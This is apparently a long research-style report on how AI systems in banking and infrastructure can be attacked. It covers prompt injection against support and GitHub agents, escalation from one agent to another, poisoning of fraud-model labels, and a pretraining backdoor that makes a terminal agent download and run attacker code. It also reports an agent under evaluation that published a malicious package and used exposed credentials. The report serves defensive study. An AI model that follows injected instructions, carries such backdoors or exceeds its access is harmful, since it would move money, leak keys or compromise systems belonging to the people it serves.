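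In *SoK*, a review of AI risks in critical infrastructure, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) describe how a corrupted output could lead to an unsafe action at an electricity grid. An operator uses an assistant that searches manuals, incident tickets and vendors' notices. An attacker compromises one of those sources, and the assistant recommends a switching action that is unsafe but plausible. The operator, who is short of time, tired of alarms and missing some of the facts, accepts the recommendation because it seems to follow procedure. Other tools may then reuse the same false information, which delays recovery. Thapa and colleagues list automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's advice too readily, among the ways human control can fail. Their scenario is an illustration, and they do not measure how often operators would accept such advice.

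A tool call determines more of the final action than a score does, because the model also fills in details such as the amount and the recipient. Help Net Security's *Google's $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust* (2026) describes a demonstration with a customer support agent that Google built. The agent reads a return request, writes a short program to calculate any deduction, and records the refund in a database. In the attack, a customer with a $149 order tells it to refund $10,000 and to run code that reveals the server's environment variables. An agent with a shared database connection and no isolation for its code could authorise the payment and expose the company's keys.

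A customer's text may override an instruction telling the model never to refund more than the order's value. If software outside the model enforces the same rule, this customer can get at most $149. Google's demonstration is about the consequences of an agent's permissions, and it does not measure how often customers could talk the agent into a false refund.

An agent's real authority can also exceed what its designers or attackers expect. *A WIF of Fresh Access*, by the AI security company Pillar Security, describes an attack that began with a public post on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and ended in the compromise of a Google Cloud project. Credentials from one of Google's automated workflows had more rights than the company's researcher had assumed.

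### What a backdoor does to the bank's figures

Suppose a backdoor makes the fraud model release any payment with a certain reference. The bank receives 2,000 fraudulent payments a day and normally catches 90% of them, or 1,800. The attacker sends 20 of the 2,000, and a clean model would have caught 18 of those. With the backdoor, all 20 go out:

(1,800 − 18) ÷ 2,000 = 1,782 ÷ 2,000 = 89.1%

At $7,000 each, the 18 extra payments are worth $126,000 a day. Whether the bank notices depends on how much its detection rate varies anyway. If the model has a 90% chance of catching each fraud, independently of the others, the standard deviation of the daily number caught is

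√(2,000 × 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 13.4

The drop of 18 is therefore about 1.3 standard deviations. An ordinary day would be at least that bad about one time in eleven, so no sensible alarm would go off. But the losses add up in proportion to the number of days, while the random variation grows only with its square root. After 30 days the bank has caught 540 fewer frauds than expected:

540 ÷ (13.4 × √30) ≈ 7.3 standard deviations

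Chance is very unlikely to explain a gap that large. The drop reaches three standard deviations, a common alarm threshold, after five days. An attacker who knows this can delay the alarm by taking less. If only four extra payments a day got through, the drop would be 1.6 standard deviations after 30 days and would take more than three months to reach the threshold.

The calculation assumes that the bank eventually learns which released payments were fraudulent. It usually learns this from victims' complaints, but some frauds have no victim who will complain, such as a payment that launders money between two of the attacker's accounts. If nobody reports the attacker's 20 payments, the bank knows of only 1,980 frauds a day and has caught 1,782 of them, which is exactly 90%, so its detection rate appears unchanged. Slow complaints are a milder problem. If victims take three weeks to notice,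 the bank cannot complete its 30-day comparison until about seven weeks after the attack starts.

The usual detection rate must also be stable. Over 30 days, chance alone moves it by only about 0.12 percentage points, but a new kind of scam could easily move it by a whole point, more than the backdoor's 0.9. Frauds are also not always independent. If they came in batches of ten that the model either caught or missed together, the random variation would be about three times as large, and the 30-day drop would be only 2.3 standard deviations. A bank that compared payments from similar accounts, or with similar references, would have a better chance of noticing the attack, because the attacker's 20 payments would be a larger share of such a group than of all 2,000.

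### When wrong decisions become training data

The model's decision to hold or release a payment affects which label the payment receives. An analyst reviews each held payment and records a verdict. The bank labels a released payment "legitimate" unless somebody disputes it before the next retraining.

In 30 days the backdoor releases 600 of the attacker's payments, all containing the trigger. If nobody disputes them, the bank's own procedures label them as legitimate, and they enter the next training set. The label supplier may have planted far fewer examples to create the backdoor.

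For logistic regression, the effect on the next model follows from the balance equation given earlier. If the trigger is one of the model's features and the penalty on large weights is small, training makes the errors on records with that feature cancel out. This means that

average score of records with the trigger ≈ share of those records labelled "fraud"

Suppose a bank holds payments that score above 0.7. If victims dispute 40% of the 600 payments in time, the next model gives payments with the trigger an average score of about 0.4 and releases most of them. If victims dispute 80%, the average rises to 0.8, and the retraining works against the attacker because the model learns that the trigger is a sign of fraud. However, if the training data also included 100 of the supplier's original records, all labelled legitimate, the share labelled fraud would fall to 480 out of 700, or 69%, and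 the average score would drop to just below the threshold.

So complaints that arrive quickly can remove a backdoor without anyone knowing it existed, while late ones can keep it going. Late complaints also complicate the clean-up. A bank that finds and deletes the false labels still has the 600 payments, which look like ordinary records from a reliable source. If it does not know the trigger, it has to recheck every payment the compromised model released.

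### A backdoor that makes an agent run commands

Poisoned data can also lead to a tool call. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* follows one attack from web text to a command on a user's machine. Xinyan Hu, Pingbang Hu and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, published it in October 2026. The attacker can add documents to the pre-training data but has no access to later stages and knows nothing about the finished product, an agent that carries out requests by typing commands into a terminal. The backdoor makes the agent type a command that downloads a program from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker can replace that program at any time, so the fixed command lets them do anything the agent's user account is allowed to do.

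Hu and colleagues trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, using the Qwen3 design. Each model was trained on the same 100 billion tokens from FineWeb, and 0.1% of the tokens were poison. Every model then went through three stages of clean post-training. The first stage was fine-tuning on about 150,000 examples of terminal tasks, general instructions and safe replies. The second was preference training with DPO on 9,369 pairs of answers about safety, and the third was group relative policy optimisation on 200 terminal tasks that software could check.

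The researchers compared two kinds of poison. A demonstration was an invented conversation in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the command. A declaration stated the connection between trigger and command as a fact, in an ordinary-looking text such as a forum answer or a note about a software change. Declarations worked much better, and they contain no conversation format for a filter to look for.

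There were two kinds of trigger as well. A rare trigger is a string that does not occur in normal text, so the attacker has to put it somewhere the agent will read it. An ordinary trigger is a family of file paths that contain a certain company's name. These paths already exist on the company's machines, and an employee may type one in a normal request, so the attacker doesn't need to do anything once the agent is in use.

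For each trigger, Hu and colleagues wrote about 1,000 new requests and ran each model on every request 32 times. Their main measure counts a request as a success for the attacker if at least one of the 32 attempts contains the command. The table gives this measure and the single-attempt success rate for declarations after all post-training, averaged over three training runs.

| Parameters | Ordinary trigger, at least 1 of 32 | Ordinary trigger, single attempt | Rare trigger, at least 1 of 32 | Rare trigger, single attempt |
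|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The headline figure of 92.7% is how often the agent runs the command at least once in 32 attempts. A single attempt succeeds about half the time. Hu and colleagues argue that the 32-attempt figure is the fairer measure, because an agent in use encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success.

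The two measures together also show that success depends heavily on the request. If every request with the rare trigger had the same 1.8% chance on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in 32 would be

1 − (1 − 0.018)³² ≈ 44%

The measured figure is only 10.5%. A few requests triggered the backdoor repeatedly and most never did, so an attacker who has to plant a rare string would often fail, however many times the agent read it.

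Models trained without poison never produced the command, with or without a trigger. The poisoned models never produced it on a standard set of terminal tasks after post-training. When Hu and colleagues removed the rare trigger from the test requests, the poisoned models produced the command in at most 0.06% of attempts. The poisoned models did as well as the clean ones on tests of ability. At 4 billion parameters, they averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pre-training, compared with 58.3% for the clean model.

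The controls are weaker for the ordinary trigger. Its test requests all asked for help setting up a machine, and downloading and running a program is a natural answer to such requests. Hu and colleagues do not report how the poisoned models handled similar requests with another company's name in the path. Comparison with the clean models shows that the poison caused the behaviour, but some of the 92.7% may be due to the kind of request rather than the company's name. If so, the backdoor would be less precise and more dangerous to other users.

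The amount of poison required is another reason for caution. The smaller trials used documents of about 200 tokens, so poisoning 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus would take about 500,000 of them. At the survival rates Graf and colleagues measured, an attacker would have to post more than 12 million web comments to get that many into a corpus, compared with about 6,300 to get 250 in. Commercial training sets are much larger than 100 billion tokens, so poisoning the same share would take even more documents.

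With 2,500 documents, the rare trigger still worked on 1.4% of requests in the largest model, though that result comes from one training run and the single-attempt rate was 0.07%. The command did not appear in any run with 250 documents, which had been enough for Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor.

With both triggers, the attack succeeded more often on larger models, and Hu and colleagues expect commercial-size models to be at least as vulnerable. Three model sizes are weak evidence for that forecast, especially since success rates at 1.7 billion parameters ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% across training runs. The researchers also counted commands in the model's text without running them. A second model judged that 98.5% of the commands produced with the ordinary trigger would have worked if pasted into a terminal. On a real machine, the agent's permissions or a request for confirmation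 could still block the command.

### Why preference training left this backdoor in place

Clean preference training almost eliminated the fine-tuning backdoor in Sanderson and colleagues' experiments on sequential poisoning. It made hardly any difference in the 4-billion-parameter model here, where the ordinary trigger succeeded on 92.0% of requests after fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after the final stage.

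The most likely reason is that the preference training targeted the behavior behind one backdoor but not the other. Sanderson and colleagues' backdoor made models comply with harmful requests, which developers use preference training to discourage. The agent's backdoor made it type a command in reply to a harmless request. The 9,369 pairs concerned safe conversation and probably did little to change how the model set up a machine. Souly and colleagues similarly found that examples aimed directly at their German backdoor suppressed it far faster than general clean training did.

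The amount of training also differed. Sanderson and colleagues planted their backdoor with as few as 90 examples during fine-tuning, while this one came from hundreds of thousands of documents spread across pre-training. After about 120,000 weight updates in pre-training, the DPO stage made about 220 small ones.

Hu and colleagues suggest another explanation. Demonstrations may teach a model a pattern of reply, which later conversations overwrite, whereas declarations may teach it something like a belief, which clean post-training never contradicts. In the largest model, declarations reached 92.7% with the ordinary trigger and demonstrations only 3.2%, so the form of the poison matters. But the figures do not show that it affects whether a backdoor survives DPO. The demonstration backdoor was already down at 3.3% after fine-tuning, and DPO did not weaken it further. The hypothesis may explain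 why one backdoor was strong and the other weak before DPO began.

Comparing these two experiments cannot settle the question because they differ in the behaviour, the stage of the attack, the amount of poison and the preference data. A useful test would add terminal tasks with company paths to the preference pairs. If the backdoor then disappeared, the content of the pairs would be the better explanation.

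### Escalation from one agent to another

An agent's authority also includes whatever it can get other agents to do:

reach of agent i = rights of i, plus the reach of every agent that i can trigger

This is an upper limit, because the other agent may refuse the request. In June 2026, Pillar Security reported to Google that an agent's reach far exceeded its own rights in one of Google's public code repositories.

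The repository holds the Python version of Google's Agent Development Kit, which developers use to build agents. Anyone on GitHub can open an issue (a public report of a problem) or a pull request (a proposed change to the code). *I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes two classes of agent in this repository. Agents with few permissions read whatever the public submitted and could comment on it or label it. More powerful agents started only when a trusted project member requested them in a comment.

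But the public-facing agent posted its comments from adk-bot, a user account that was a trusted collaborator. An outsider who got the agent to post the right words could therefore start the powerful agent, because the gate checked which account had posted the comment but had no way to identify who had caused the post. Hardy's compiler had the same weakness, except that here one confused deputy triggered another.

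Lisichkin tested this on a copy of the system in his company's laboratory. At first the model ignored his instructions because it had been told to follow the project's rules for contributors. He then disguised the request as a step that those rules required, and the agent posted the comment. The second agent then started. It had no effective limits on its tools, so he could use it to run code and obtain a temporary access token.

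An attacker with the token could not change the repository's code, but could edit other people's comments, approve proposed changes in the name of an automated reviewer, and dismiss requests for human review. The attacker could therefore submit malicious code and forge a record in which a project member had asked for a review and the reviewer had found no problems. Controlling the agents would thus let the attacker recommend the code to a person, who would still have to accept it.

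Google declined to pay a reward for the first report. It replied that the attack "still requires a maintainer to take an action to merge the malicious PR", because the project did not merge changes automatically after a bot's review. It did credit Lisichkin and strengthen the repository's defences. Google is right that the attacker never gained permission to merge, but the attack was designed to make it more likely that a maintainer would rely on the forged record and merge the code.

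Within days of his first discovery, Google added two more workflows with the same flaw. One agent analysed every new issue, and the other wrote code to fix an issue when a trusted account asked. The first agent could again make that request as adk-bot. This time the attacker could run any program on the machine that hosted the second agent. A filter limited the second agent to two command-line programs, but one of them can start other programs, and the filter did not check the files the agent wrote. The machine also held three long-lived credentials: the bot's personal token, a Google API key and credentials for a cloud service account.

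It is not known how much access those credentials would have given an attacker. Lisichkin could not determine whether the bot's token had permission to change the main code directly. Google told him that outside code had to pass a further internal import and review before it reached the codebase, and that the service account belonged to a separate project, where its access included Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for AI models. The import and review protect the codebase, but they would not stop an attacker from using the service account, because doing so does not require merging any code.

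The Hacker News' *Google Deletes 3 ADK AI Workflows After Malicious GitHub Issue* (2026) found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw or tampered with a released version of the kit. Google deleted the affected workflows in a change dated 9 June, four days after the second report. The Hacker News asked Pillar where it had run the second demonstration but had received no answer by publication. Lisichkin calls the case the first practical attack by one agent on another in a real production system. The agents and their permissions were real, but his account of the first attack describes a laboratory copy, and Pillar has a commercial interest in the claim.

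A second agent is not always necessary. Lisichkin (2026), in *My Agentic Trust Issues*, had reported a month earlier that a single public issue could lead to complete control over the repository of Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. The agent that read the issue ran on a machine with valuable credentials. Separating the public agent from the privileged one, as the Agent Development Kit's repository did, is sensible, but it works only if the public agent cannot start the privileged one.

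Fadilpašić (2026), in *Experts say they were able to create a rogue agent*, reports that researchers needed only one edit permission to create a rogue agent on Google's AI platform, and that one compromised agent could take over all the others in the same project. Whether that escalation is horizontal or vertical depends on the rights of the agents taken over.

*ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP* (2026), published in October by the Russian technology site iXBT, describes a wider set of demonstrations by Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent researcher who attacked systems connected with Google, JPMorgan Chase and the French and US governments, among others. Many of the attacks involved the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect AI applications to tools and data. One agent picked up a malicious instruction and passed it on as a normal task. The next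 agent carried out the task because it came from inside the system, although the agent might have refused the same request from outside. Some attacks made a server send requests to internal addresses that outsiders cannot reach.

Mohiuddin calls this "protocol pivoting". Markus Vervier of the security company X41 D-Sec objects that it is essentially a form of prompt injection. They disagree mostly about the name, since both describe hostile text reaching a program that has more rights than the text's author. The flaws varied in severity. One in a tool from the security company Rapid7 scored 2.7 out of 10, and one in Google's database toolbox scored 8. Google's software had followed redirects to internal addresses without checking them properly. Google fixed it by restricting the addresses, a conventional repair that did not involve the model.

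### A compromised vendor that serves many banks

A bank that buys its fraud model from a vendor shares that model, and any backdoor in it, with the vendor's other customers. *Cyber-Financial Contagion* (Leytes, 2026) simulates how a compromise at one AI vendor might spread through a banking system. Leytes works at NICE Actimize, which sells software to combat financial crime. The simulation uses only artificial data, and he warns against reading the results as forecasts for real institutions.

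The simulated system has 60 vendors and 220 banks, with 2,476 service links between vendors and banks and 1,400 financial exposures between banks. The largest vendor serves 194 of the 220 banks. Leytes makes several further assumptions about how trouble spreads:

- In each time step, a compromised vendor has a 10% chance of compromising any other vendor with which it shares a customer. It has an 18% chance of recovering.
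- A compromised vendor impairs the banks that use it, more often if they depend heavily on AI. The model makes no distinction between a service failure, a corrupted model and stolen data.
- Once a bank's impairment reaches 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, it causes losses at other banks in proportion to their exposures. A bank defaults if its losses exceed most of its required capital.

The simulations, each covering about a month, gave these average results:

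| Vendor compromised first | Banks impaired at the peak | Banks that default | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among the most critical | 128 | 8.1 | $1,612 billion |
| Of middling importance | 71 | 1.4 | $194 billion |
| Of low importance | 12 | 0 | 0 |

When two of the most critical vendors failed at the same time, 187 banks were impaired and the loss reached $3,021 billion. The loss rose from $1,612 billion to $2,342 billion when the most critical vendor took twice as long to repair its systems.

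These results depend heavily on the first assumption. In the artificial system, a typical vendor shares at least one customer with about 41 others, so the number of vendors that one compromised vendor would infect before it recovered is at first about

0.10 × 41 ÷ 0.18 ≈ 22.8

The reproduction number is above one, so the compromise can spread and a wide outbreak is almost certain from the start. To bring the number below one, the chance of infection would have to fall from 10% to less than 0.44%. But two vendors don't gain access to each other's systems just by serving the same bank, and Leytes acknowledges that real attackers would need shared code or shared login systems to move between them.

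The step from a bad model to a financial loss is just as uncertain. Under the simulation's formula, a bank with an impairment of 0.4 costs each counterparty 22% of the exposure between them. But a bank whose fraud screening has got worse can still repay what it borrowed from other banks, at least until its own losses become very large. The published algorithm also lets a bank's impairment rise but never fall, even after its vendor has recovered. The dollar figures are therefore weak evidence of what a poisoned fraud model would cost. The simulation better supports a simpler point, that the damage depends on how many banks rely on the same vendor. Ten compromised vendors of low importance impaired only about 27 banks.

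Leytes also argues that fraud screening could deteriorate for weeks before the losses became large enough for a regulator to measure. The payment example supports this for a single bank, which would need at least five days to detect the decline even if it learned of every fraud at once. If 30 similar banks shared a vendor and the same backdoor released 20 payments a day at each, the attacker would gain 30 times as much, but the banks together would catch 540 fewer frauds in one day. If frauds were labelled promptly, a regulator or vendor with all 30 banks' figures could see a drop of seven standard deviations on the first day, while each bank alone would need a month to see one that large.

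## Whether escalation is easier than in conventional computing

An attacker who poisons a fraud model that 30 banks share can affect payments at all of them without logging in to any. This suggests that privilege escalation is easier in AI systems than in ordinary software, but the comparison depends on how ease is measured. A route that requires less access than another may be harder to detect, but it may also work less reliably or take months longer.

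### The argument from access control

An operating system controls access to files and other protected objects through a reference monitor, an idea James Anderson described in a 1972 study for the US Air Force. The monitor has to check every attempt by a program to use a protected object, resist tampering and be small enough for people to verify that it works.

The monitor enforces whatever policy its owner chooses. In 1977, Kenneth Biba proposed a policy to protect integrity, which gives every program and every object a level. A higher level means that the program or object is more trustworthy. If I(s) is the level of program s and I(o) is the level of object o, the strict version of the policy has two main rules:

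s may write to o only if I(o) ≤ I(s)

s may read o only if I(s) ≤ I(o)

The first rule stops an untrusted program from altering trusted data. The second stops a trusted program from reading bad data and acting on it.

Suppose the bank's label supplier has level 1 and the fraud model's weights have level 3. Under the first rule, the supplier cannot write to the weights. The training job must write to them, so it needs level 3, but then the second rule forbids it to read the supplier's labels. Biba also described a looser policy, under which a program may read anything but drops to the level of the least trustworthy thing it has read. The training job would then drop to level 1 when it opened the labels and could no longer write to the weights. The bank must either treat its fraud model as no more trustworthy than its supplier or make an exception for training.

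The argument that AI systems are easier to attack rests on this exception. Developers intend training data to change a model's behaviour. The supplier therefore influences the payment decision through the bank's own training job and screening software, without any access check failing. A patch could remove the Linux kernel flaw that the Copy Fail attacker needed, but no patch can stop data from influencing a model without also stopping the model from learning.

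Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel, of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, conclude in *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (2020) that neural networks have different kinds of vulnerabilities from classical software because they are built differently. Programmers write conventional software directly, whereas the developer of a neural network chooses the data, the training algorithm and the untrained model, and the algorithm then produces the trained model. They also thought that an attacker might have very little chance of tampering with public data in a targeted way, but later work by Carlini and colleagues on expired web domains suggests that this was too optimistic.

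### What ordinary integrity checks miss

Cesarano and Monperrus identify four properties that defenders of conventional software can often rely on and that AI systems lack: verifiability, versioning, observability and traceability.

Verifiability means that anyone who receives a file can independently confirm that it is what its producer claims. Developers can make ordinary software verifiable through reproducible builds, in which the same source code and build environment always produce an identical file. An outsider can then rebuild the program and compare hashes to detect tampering.

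Training a large model twice does not give identical files, partly because computers round numbers. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the result to 100, and the same happens when it adds another 0.4. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. Graphics processors do not always add numbers in the same order, and the resulting differences grow over millions of updates.

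A backdoored checkpoint can therefore have a valid signature. A digital signature proves that the holder of a secret key approved a file with a particular fingerprint. At the bank, this could happen as follows:

1. The supplier delivers altered data, D′.
2. The training job records the fingerprint of D′ and computes the weights θ′.
3. The training system signs θ′, with a statement that this job produced it from this dataset.
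4. The deployment software finds the signature valid and loads the model.

The signed statement is true because the job did produce θ′ from D′. The signature check would fail only if someone changed the file afterwards.

Cesarano and Monperrus describe a more serious case, in which an attacker controls the machines that do the training. Code that the signed statement doesn't mention may then plant the backdoor, which makes the statement false even though its signature is still valid. Frameworks such as SLSA and in-toto, which set rules for signing records of how software was made, shift trust from the file to whoever signs for it, so they don't solve this problem.

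Rerunning the training does not expose the backdoor either. If an attacker compromised the original machines, retraining on clean ones will produce a different file. But retraining an untampered model would too, so the mismatch is not evidence of tampering. If the attacker poisoned the data, a model retrained on the same data can learn the backdoor again. Perfectly repeatable training would then be misleading, because the two backdoored files would match and the model would appear clean.

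The problem is smaller for simple models. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights has exactly one best solution, so two careful runs on the same data should agree to many decimal places. If the bank used such a model, it could detect a swapped checkpoint by retraining, although it would still miss the false labels.

Versioning lets operators fix every component at a known version and return to that combination later. Package managers do this for ordinary software with a lockfile, a list of exact versions. AI components also depend on each other in ways that lockfiles do not record. For example, a retrieval index works only with the embedding model that produced its vectors. If a bank updates the embedding model but keeps the old index, its assistant will find less relevant documents without reporting an error. An intruder could cause the same mismatch, and a bank that never recorded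 the working combination might be unable to restore it. If an outside provider has withdrawn the old model, the bank cannot restore that combination at all.

Observability means that operators can notice a change in a system's behaviour and work out which component caused it. In conventional software, a mismatched component often causes a crash or an error message that points to the fault. Cesarano and Monperrus contrast this with a guardrail, a filter on a model's outputs, that starts to block valid answers after an update while the system keeps running and reports no error.

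Traceability means that operators can list everything that went into a model and everything derived from it. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported more than 1,000 confirmed instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion captioned images. It recommended withdrawing models trained on the dataset where feasible, but no software linked the dataset to those models or to later models built from them. A company that discovered a backdoor in a widely used dataset would face the same difficulty. A full record must also include release decisions, because a change to a test threshold can put a different model into production even if the data and training stay the same.

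These gaps make an attack harder to detect and undo, but they do not help an attacker poison a dataset or make a model learn from the poisoned data. Cesarano and Monperrus derive the gaps from how AI systems work and do not measure how often attackers exploit them. Some of the gaps also exist outside AI. For example, customers of an ordinary online service usually cannot stop its owner from changing it.

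### Where conventional attacks have the advantage

An attacker who can run code on the bank's payment server can choose the payment, amount and account, and may see within seconds whether the command worked. The label supplier has to wait for the next training run, may never see the new model's scores, and may not know why a failed attack didn't work. Code execution therefore gives much better control than poisoning, although it usually requires more access at the start.

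Conventional software can also contain hidden changes. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson described a compiler that added a secret password to the Unix login program whenever it compiled that program. The compiler also recognised its own source code and inserted the code for both behaviours into each new version of itself. Thompson could then delete the malicious lines from the source code, so that reading it would not reveal the backdoor. Rebuilding with the same compiler would still reproduce the backdoor, just as retraining on poisoned data can.

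David Wheeler proposed a test that can expose Thompson's compiler. Defenders compile its source code with a second, unrelated compiler, then use the result to compile the same source again. If the original compiler has no backdoor, the final file should match it exactly. The test requires repeatable builds, which large training runs and many ordinary programs lack. Thompson's example shows that conventional software can hide a backdoor as thoroughly as a trained model can, but defenders have a better test for conventional software.

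Few conventional systems fully follow Biba's rules. Since Vista, Windows has given programs and files integrity levels, but by default it blocks only writing to a higher level, not reading from a lower one. Ordinary business software routinely reads untrusted data. Suppose a clerk who may edit suppliers' details, but may not make payments, changes the account number in a supplier's record. The accounts software sends the next payment to the new account, and no access check fails. The clerk controls the result more precisely than someone who poisons a model, and does not have to wait for retraining.

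A changed account number affects payments to only one supplier, and an auditor who looks at the record can see what happened. By contrast, two false labels in the earlier eight-payment example made the model release a payment of $7,000, an amount that did not appear in the data. Ordinary records are also easier to check before use. In 1987, David Clark and David Wilson proposed an integrity model in which approved procedures validate untrusted input before it can change trusted data. For example, the accounts software could compare the new account number with the supplier's contract. The bank often has nothing to check a fraud label against, because only the victim may know whether a payment was fraudulent.

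Poisoning can also fail at several points. Filters discarded most of the pages carrying Graf and colleagues' test comments. Later training may remove the effect, as clean preference training almost did with Sanderson and colleagues' fine-tuning backdoor. The trigger may never appear in use, and poisoned pre-training data may take many months to have any effect.

#### What real attackers do

Researchers often test models with attacks that use gradients, which measure how a small change to each number in an input would change the model's loss. Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues from universities and industry concluded that "Real attackers don't compute gradients." According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), they could not identify anyone who had used gradients in a real-world attack. *A No-Defense Defense Against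 Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still cites their conclusion for systems that detect network intrusions. It adds that outsiders normally cannot see such a system's gradients or send it test queries, and that simple changes made without knowledge of the model are more practical.

Smith and Ingram cite the same work to support their preference for conventional methods. The finding is a good reason to doubt that criminals will soon use optimised poisoning like that of Costa and colleagues. It is weaker evidence about poisoning in general, because many poisoning methods, such as the messages Twitter users sent to corrupt Tay, do not need gradients.

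Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, also found limited evidence of real attacks. They noted that a 2022 survey of poisoning had not marked any real-life examples, and argued that most companies did not need models hardened against attack. But they pointed out that a mistake caused by an attacker may cost far more than an ordinary one. Someone who receives a loan by mistake may return the money or face legal action, whereas a fraudster may already have moved it to a country that will not cooperate. Their review predates the agents that now act directly on model outputs, so it may understate the current risk.

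### A chain of five steps

A poisoning attack succeeds only if every step works. The table gives invented probabilities for an outsider who wants the bank's fraud model to release a payment.

| Step | Chance, given that the earlier steps worked | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| The bank collects the attacker's records | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The records pass the bank's filters | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| The model learns the intended behaviour | 0.5 | 0.2 |
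| The new model passes its tests and goes into use | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| The attacker's payment triggers the behaviour and no other check stops it | 0.5 | 0.09 |

The overall chance is

0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.09

The attack therefore fails 91% of the time, although each step has at least an even chance of working. This calculation does not require the steps to be independent, because each figure is the probability that a step works once the earlier ones have succeeded.

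An attacker may be able to try more than once. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.09)ⁿ

This gives 61% for ten attempts and just over 90% for 25. But attempts on the same system often fail for the same reason. Suppose the 0.5 in the third step means that half of all models can learn the behaviour and the other half never will. The chance of at least one success in ten attempts is then

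0.5 × (1 − (1 − 0.18)¹⁰) ≈ 43%

and no number of attempts can raise it above 50%. The rare trigger in Hu and colleagues' experiment showed a similar pattern.

A better entry point removes some of the steps. The label supplier's records already go to the bank, so the first probability becomes 1 and the overall chance doubles to 0.18. Someone who can replace the model file needs only the last two steps:

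0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45

If that attacker must first steal the right credential, and succeeds with probability q, the overall chance is 0.45q, which exceeds 0.09 when q is above 0.2. With these figures, stealing the credential is then a better option than poisoning the data, provided the two attempts require similar resources.

Attacks through retrieval don't have to wait for the model to be retrained. If the fourth step disappears and the other figures stay the same, the chance per attempt rises only from 0.09 to 0.10. However, the attacker might be able to try again the next day, whereas a bank that retrains monthly allows only 12 attempts a year.

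These numbers illustrate the arithmetic and are not estimates. Lowering every probability by 0.1 would reduce the result to 3.6%, and raising every one by 0.1 would increase it to 19.4%. Published measurements cover different steps in different systems, so multiplying them would not describe any real attack. A conventional attack also has several steps, such as obtaining an account, finding an unpatched flaw and avoiding detection. Without figures for those steps, 9% could be higher or lower than a conventional attack's chance of success.

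### What documented incidents show

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The catalogue includes exercises as well as real attacks, so its total is not a count of actual incidents. MITRE (2024) described one set of new case studies as "based on real-world attacks or realistic red teaming exercises". CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* counts 57 case studies in the May 2026 release and calls them real attacks on real systems, but its opening example is an exercise. In 2020, Microsoft's security testers sent many queries to an internal model that allocated cloud resources in order to copy it, then used the copy to find inputs that made the original approve requests it should have denied.

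The MITRE ATLAS catalogue is also a poor guide to whether attacks are becoming more common. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that one project helped add more than 20 case studies and made it easier to submit new material. The catalogue would have grown even if the number of attacks had stayed the same.

Other reviews are selective as well. OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, publishes quarterly roundups of incidents involving generative AI and describes them as selections. The one for the second quarter of 2026 had six cases. SC Media highlights three groups of incidents from the roundup for the third quarter:

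- In the intrusion at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents ran code on 41 machines that process datasets and reached private repositories.
- Two waves of self-spreading malware infected software packages, and the first led to the theft of some credentials from two OpenAI employees' devices.
- An Anthropic agent under evaluation published a malicious package that ran on 15 real systems, then used credentials exposed by the package to enter a security company's infrastructure.

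These incidents were serious, but SC Media mentions no altered model or manipulated decision in any of them.

The next table combines these three cases with others that had a known effect outside a laboratory. It sorts them by the highest layer whose contents or behaviour someone is known to have changed. Theft of credentials, private data or computing power does not count as changing a layer.

| Highest layer changed | Number | Incidents |
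|---|---|---|
| None known | 5 | The torchtriton package (2022); LiteLLM, the self-spreading malware, the Hugging Face intrusion and the Anthropic agent's package (all 2026) |
| Data | 1 | The tarpit page that entered the FineWeb corpus |
| Inference | 3 | Tay; the ransomware samples that misled VirusTotal; Germain's false web page |
| Decision | 1 | The deception of a tax authority's facial recognition system |

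The tax authority case comes from a MITRE fact sheet, which attributes losses of more than $77 million to "an adversarial attack" on the system. That term usually means deceptive inputs rather than poisoned training data. The case is strong evidence that people can profit by fooling a model whose outputs an organisation acts on, but it does not show escalation from the data layer.

Tay is the closest of the ten cases to the kind of escalation at issue. Its users changed what it learned, and it then published offensive messages from Microsoft's account, which those users had no right to use. It could count as a decision-layer case, because its software posted the messages automatically. The VirusTotal attackers also corrupted a system through its data, but it is not known what anyone did with the wrong classifications. Germain and the tarpit operators were not trying to gain anyone else's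 rights.

The table covers ten incidents, which is too few for percentages, and a different counting rule would change it. In the LiteLLM incident, the attackers had code inside the inference layer, because LiteLLM is software for connecting to models, but nobody reported a changed output. The table omits malicious model files and hidden instructions aimed at assistants' memories, because reports of these describe the attempts but not their effects on users.

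Undetected attacks are a larger problem. A company may notice a stolen key when somebody uses it from a strange address, but a fraudulent payment released by a poisoned model looks like an ordinary mistake. If half of all credential thefts became public but only one in 20 decision manipulations did, the five thefts and one manipulated decision in the table would represent about ten thefts and 20 manipulations, reversing the order. These rates are invented, and nobody can calculate real ones from public reports alone. Still, if criminals often made money by poisoning models, some cases would probably have come to light through audits, arrests or unexplained losses, as the tax fraud did.

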